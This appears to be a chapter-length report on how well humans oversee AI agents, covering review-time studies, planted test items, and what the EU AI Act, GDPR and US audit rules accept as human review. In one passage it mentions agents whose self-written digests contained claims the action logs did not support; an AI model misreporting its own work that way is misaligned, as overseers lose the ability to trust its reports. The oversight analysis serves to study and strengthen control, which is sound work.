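The best test of review time is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people with at least basic programming skills completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. People found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

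Asking people how sure they were would have been much less informative, because they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed the defect. Counting clicks or keystrokes wouldn't have helped either. People spent a smaller share of their time typing when they caught a defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

However, part of the five-minute gap must come from catching the defect, because the longer time includes fixing it. Dissanayake and colleagues also compared tasks within one session, whereas Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get faster over time while approval rates stay the same. A reviewer who has learned where to look would produce the same pattern as one who has stopped looking. Faster reviews are therefore a good reason to plant some test items, but not enough to conclude that the reviewer has become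 careless.

Review time is also easy to fake. If a company requires 40 seconds for each approval, people can leave the window open and do something else. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. They add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

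*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a different measure of time for AI companies, the sum of the delays between an agent's action and a warning, between the warning and a person's review, and between the review and a fix. The total shows whether a fix would come soon enough, but not whether the reviewer looked carefully. The paper therefore pairs it with the share of planted flaws that both the software and the reviewers miss, which would be 58% in the ranking example. The company would also need to record which planted flaws reached the reviewer, to know whether the ranker or the reviewer needed improving.

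The evidence for choosing reviewers with relevant expertise is modest. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, self-described beginners in the programming language caught 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy on people monitoring automated systems as support for rotation. Mackworth's clock test also supports taking turns, since detection stayed roughly constant when two people alternated every half-hour. But the mammography results suggest that breaks may help less when the material stays on the screen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing AI suggestions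 apply to agents that act on their own, so it is even less certain that findings from the clock and mammography studies do.

Rotation also has a drawback that those experiments couldn't show. A new reviewer hasn't got used to the digest, but may not know, for example, that the bookkeeper keeps invoices in the old exports folder. A company could test the trade-off by randomly assigning some teams to rotate reviewers every two weeks and others to keep the same reviewer for three months. It would need to plant some items that anyone should recognize and others that require knowledge of the business. Rotation might raise the hit rate for the first kind and lower it for the second.

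## What law and auditing accept as human review

A company that has decided which of its agent's actions a person should see may also have to convince a regulator, a court or an auditor that the person reviews them. Suppose a company has offices in the European Union and sells shares in the United States. Its agent shortlists or rejects job applicants and pays refunds to customers, and a daily digest covers both. The company's compliance file includes the sentence "A manager reviews the agent digest daily." The EU's AI Act, EU data-protection law and American rules for auditing companies' internal controls all apply to that review. They require different evidence, and none of them sets a minimum hit rate.

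### Which agents the AI Act covers

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a system is high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act, such as recruitment or critical infrastructure, or if it is a safety component in a regulated product such as a medical device. An agent that rejects job applicants is therefore high-risk. The small shop's refund agent probably isn't, so its owner could stop reading the digest without breaching these duties.

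A company can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines classify a system the same way whether or not a person is involved. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that under the draft, a general-purpose agent could count as high-risk unless its documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses.

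The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It confirms that a type of system on the market before the deadline stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, so whether an agent stays exempt may depend largely on whether regulators treat that as a significant change.

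### Logs, reviewers and automation bias

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's online edition sets them out in *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*:

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirements | What it doesn't specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Whether anyone reads the log |
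| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding it and stopping it | How many errors they must catch |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support; the deployer monitors the system, suspends it if it may present a risk, and keeps logs for at least six months | How often, or for how long, a person must look |

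The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control, and the log must identify both people. A recruitment agent's log could satisfy Article 12 without mentioning the manager.

Article 14 also addresses automation bias, which it describes as automatically relying or over-relying on a system's output. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. A warning in the training material might make them aware, but it wouldn't show that they catch more errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most people who missed a defect in an agent's code were confident in their work. A manager could likewise know about automation bias and not suspect it in their own reading of today's digest. Langer and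 colleagues consider it an open problem how to define when overseers recognize automation bias, or when oversight is effective at all.

### Standards and guidance on effective oversight

Companies would normally look for such definitions in a harmonised standard, because authorities presume that a company following one complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standard for human oversight was still a draft in autumn 2026, and the German standards institute (DIN) took comments on it until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses on retrospective review, overloaded reviewers, the time available to react and testing for automation bias. The final standard could define "effective" oversight numerically by requiring companies to measure how many wrong outputs their reviewers catch, or it could require only a training exercise.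 In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how standards bodies write these documents.

Spain's AI agency, AESIA, recommends a "forced error" mode in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025). In this mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice. In one example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the error and enter the right dose.

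These are planted test items, but AESIA would allow them only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. That is sensible for insulin, but people may do better in a test than at work, as Evans and colleagues' radiologists did. A planted line in a digest is less dangerous, provided the software identifies it as planted before anyone acts on it. AESIA also lists 32 documents that can help companies demonstrate compliance, including manuals that describe the forced-error mode, but the list includes no record of how many errors people caught.

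The manager's daily review would also fall short of the Spanish advice on timing. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each action before it takes effect, and it doesn't particularly recommend checking afterwards. By the time the manager opens the digest, the agent may have sent the rejections. AESIA also wants the system to record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. The company could use those records to calculate how often the manager overruled the agent but, as with the approval rates for coding agents, it couldn't tell from a low rate whether the manager had looked.

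### Human involvement that can change a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction doesn't apply if someone is genuinely involved in the decision. This gives companies a reason to claim human involvement that they don't have under the AI Act.

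A joint working party of European data-protection authorities wrote in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, revised in 2018, that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's results without influencing them, the decision still counts as solely automated. A manager who reads "180 applicants rejected" in a digest of an agent's activity and then closes it would fail this test.

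In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether people had meaningfully reviewed Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that specialist staff had investigated and that two employees had to agree before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found the human involvement to be little more than symbolic. Requiring two reviewers was not enough without convincing evidence of what they had contributed.

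The GDPR test is about whether the reviewer influences decisions, not whether the review is accurate. A manager who overturned every tenth rejection at random would influence the outcome but wouldn't reliably protect qualified applicants from the agent's mistakes.

### What auditors ask for beyond a signature

Financial auditors dealt with signed but unexamined reviews long before companies had AI agents. Many companies rely on management review controls, in which a manager compares figures with expected values and investigates large differences. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, found audit firms relying too heavily on these controls. Its *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) therefore reminded auditors that checking for a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" that a review works.

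In the alert's main example, a company has four branches. Each month, the financial controller of each branch compares its expenses with the previous year's and with the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor first examines the control's design, checking that the comparison is sensible, the threshold is low enough to catch a serious error, the people are competent, and the reviews are frequent enough to find errors in time.

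The auditor then selects some of the reviews and repeats them with the information the controller used. If the auditor finds a large difference that the controller overlooked, the control may not be working, even if every form is signed. The auditor also checks what the controller did after finding a difference, and observes some of the meetings with the chief financial officer or reads summaries of them.

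PCAOB staff consider a review of detailed figures generally more precise than a review of totals, so the amount of detail the digest gives on the agent's refunds would matter. One false refund of €500 would be hard to notice in a daily total of €40,000, but might stand out in a list of refunds by customer.

If a review depends on a computer-generated report, the auditor must also test the controls that keep the report complete and accurate. This testing is especially important for an agent's digest, because the agent is describing its own work. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a sample of agents' claims by hand, they found many that the action log didn't support. An auditor also can't conclude from a lack of detected errors in the accounts that a review works. Likewise, a lack of reported incidents would not be evidence that the manager reads the digest.

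The Center for Audit Quality, an American industry body, told auditors in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) to keep focusing on testing controls, particularly those that include a review.

Repeating a review works less well when errors are rare. If an auditor repeated 25 daily reviews of a 200-line digest and one line in 5,000 was bad, the sample would have a 37% chance of containing no bad lines and a 37% chance of containing exactly one. The auditor could learn whether the manager follows up on lines that look odd, but not what share of real problems the manager catches. Auditors also look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and a wrong refund to one customer would rarely be that large.

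### Evidence for the manager's daily review

For the invented company, the three regimes would probably lead to these requests:

| Rules | Actions covered | Evidence to ask for | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, once the duties apply | Decisions about applicants | The manager's training, authority and workload; the provider's instructions; logs; records of overrides and suspensions | The share of wrong rejections the manager catches |
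| GDPR | Decisions about applicants | The information the manager considered, and cases in which the manager changed the result | Whether those changes were right |
| American audit rules | Refunds that affect the accounts | The threshold for investigating, questions the manager asked, follow-up, repeated reviews and tests of the digest's completeness | The hit rate for rare or small errors |

A record that the manager opened the digest every morning would do little to satisfy any of these rules. It supports only the second of the five claims that "a human reviews the log" can mean. The company could narrow all three gaps in the last column by planting test items and keeping the results, but neither these rules nor the card-payment standard explicitly requires it to.

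### Do oversight requirements make flawed systems acceptable?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green compared what 41 such policies expected of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Green concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to its human overseer instead of fixing the system or giving it up. They also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm these systems cause.

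Suppose the recruitment agent would wrongly reject 100 qualified applicants a year, and the company approves it because it expects the manager to reverse 90 of those rejections. If the manager reverses only 15, then 85 qualified people are wrongly turned away instead of the expected 10. The company might not have used the agent at all without the promise of review.

Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. The public would then review and approve the justification. This would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which could no longer assume that their overseers catch errors.

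People can do at least some kinds of review well. English mammogram readers checked for rare cancers for two hours without a significant decline in detection. But they had training, second readers and feedback on their results. Green's argument applies most strongly to organisations that require human review without providing such conditions.

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that a named reviewer who rarely notices errors unprompted is still useful, because the reviewer can also hear complaints, stop the system and answer for its decisions. The case for hearing complaints is strong, because a complaint gives the reviewer one case to check and a reason to doubt it, so they don't have to search a long digest for a rare error. Under Article 26, deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. An applicant who suspects a mistake can then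 ask for a person to look again.

Giving a named person authority to stop the agent is also valuable, regardless of who notices the problem. If five applicants report the same error, somebody must be able to suspend the agent that day without first finding out who is in charge. The named person can do so even if they never spotted an error in the digest.

Accountability is a weaker defense. Naming a reviewer gives applicants and regulators someone to question, but the company may also blame that person for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It would be fairer to hold responsible the executive who approved the agent and decided how much time the manager had to check it.

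The reply gives good reasons to name a reviewer, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to counting that reviewer as protection against errors nobody reports. A qualified applicant who receives a polite rejection may have no reason to suspect a mistake, and so never ask the manager to look.
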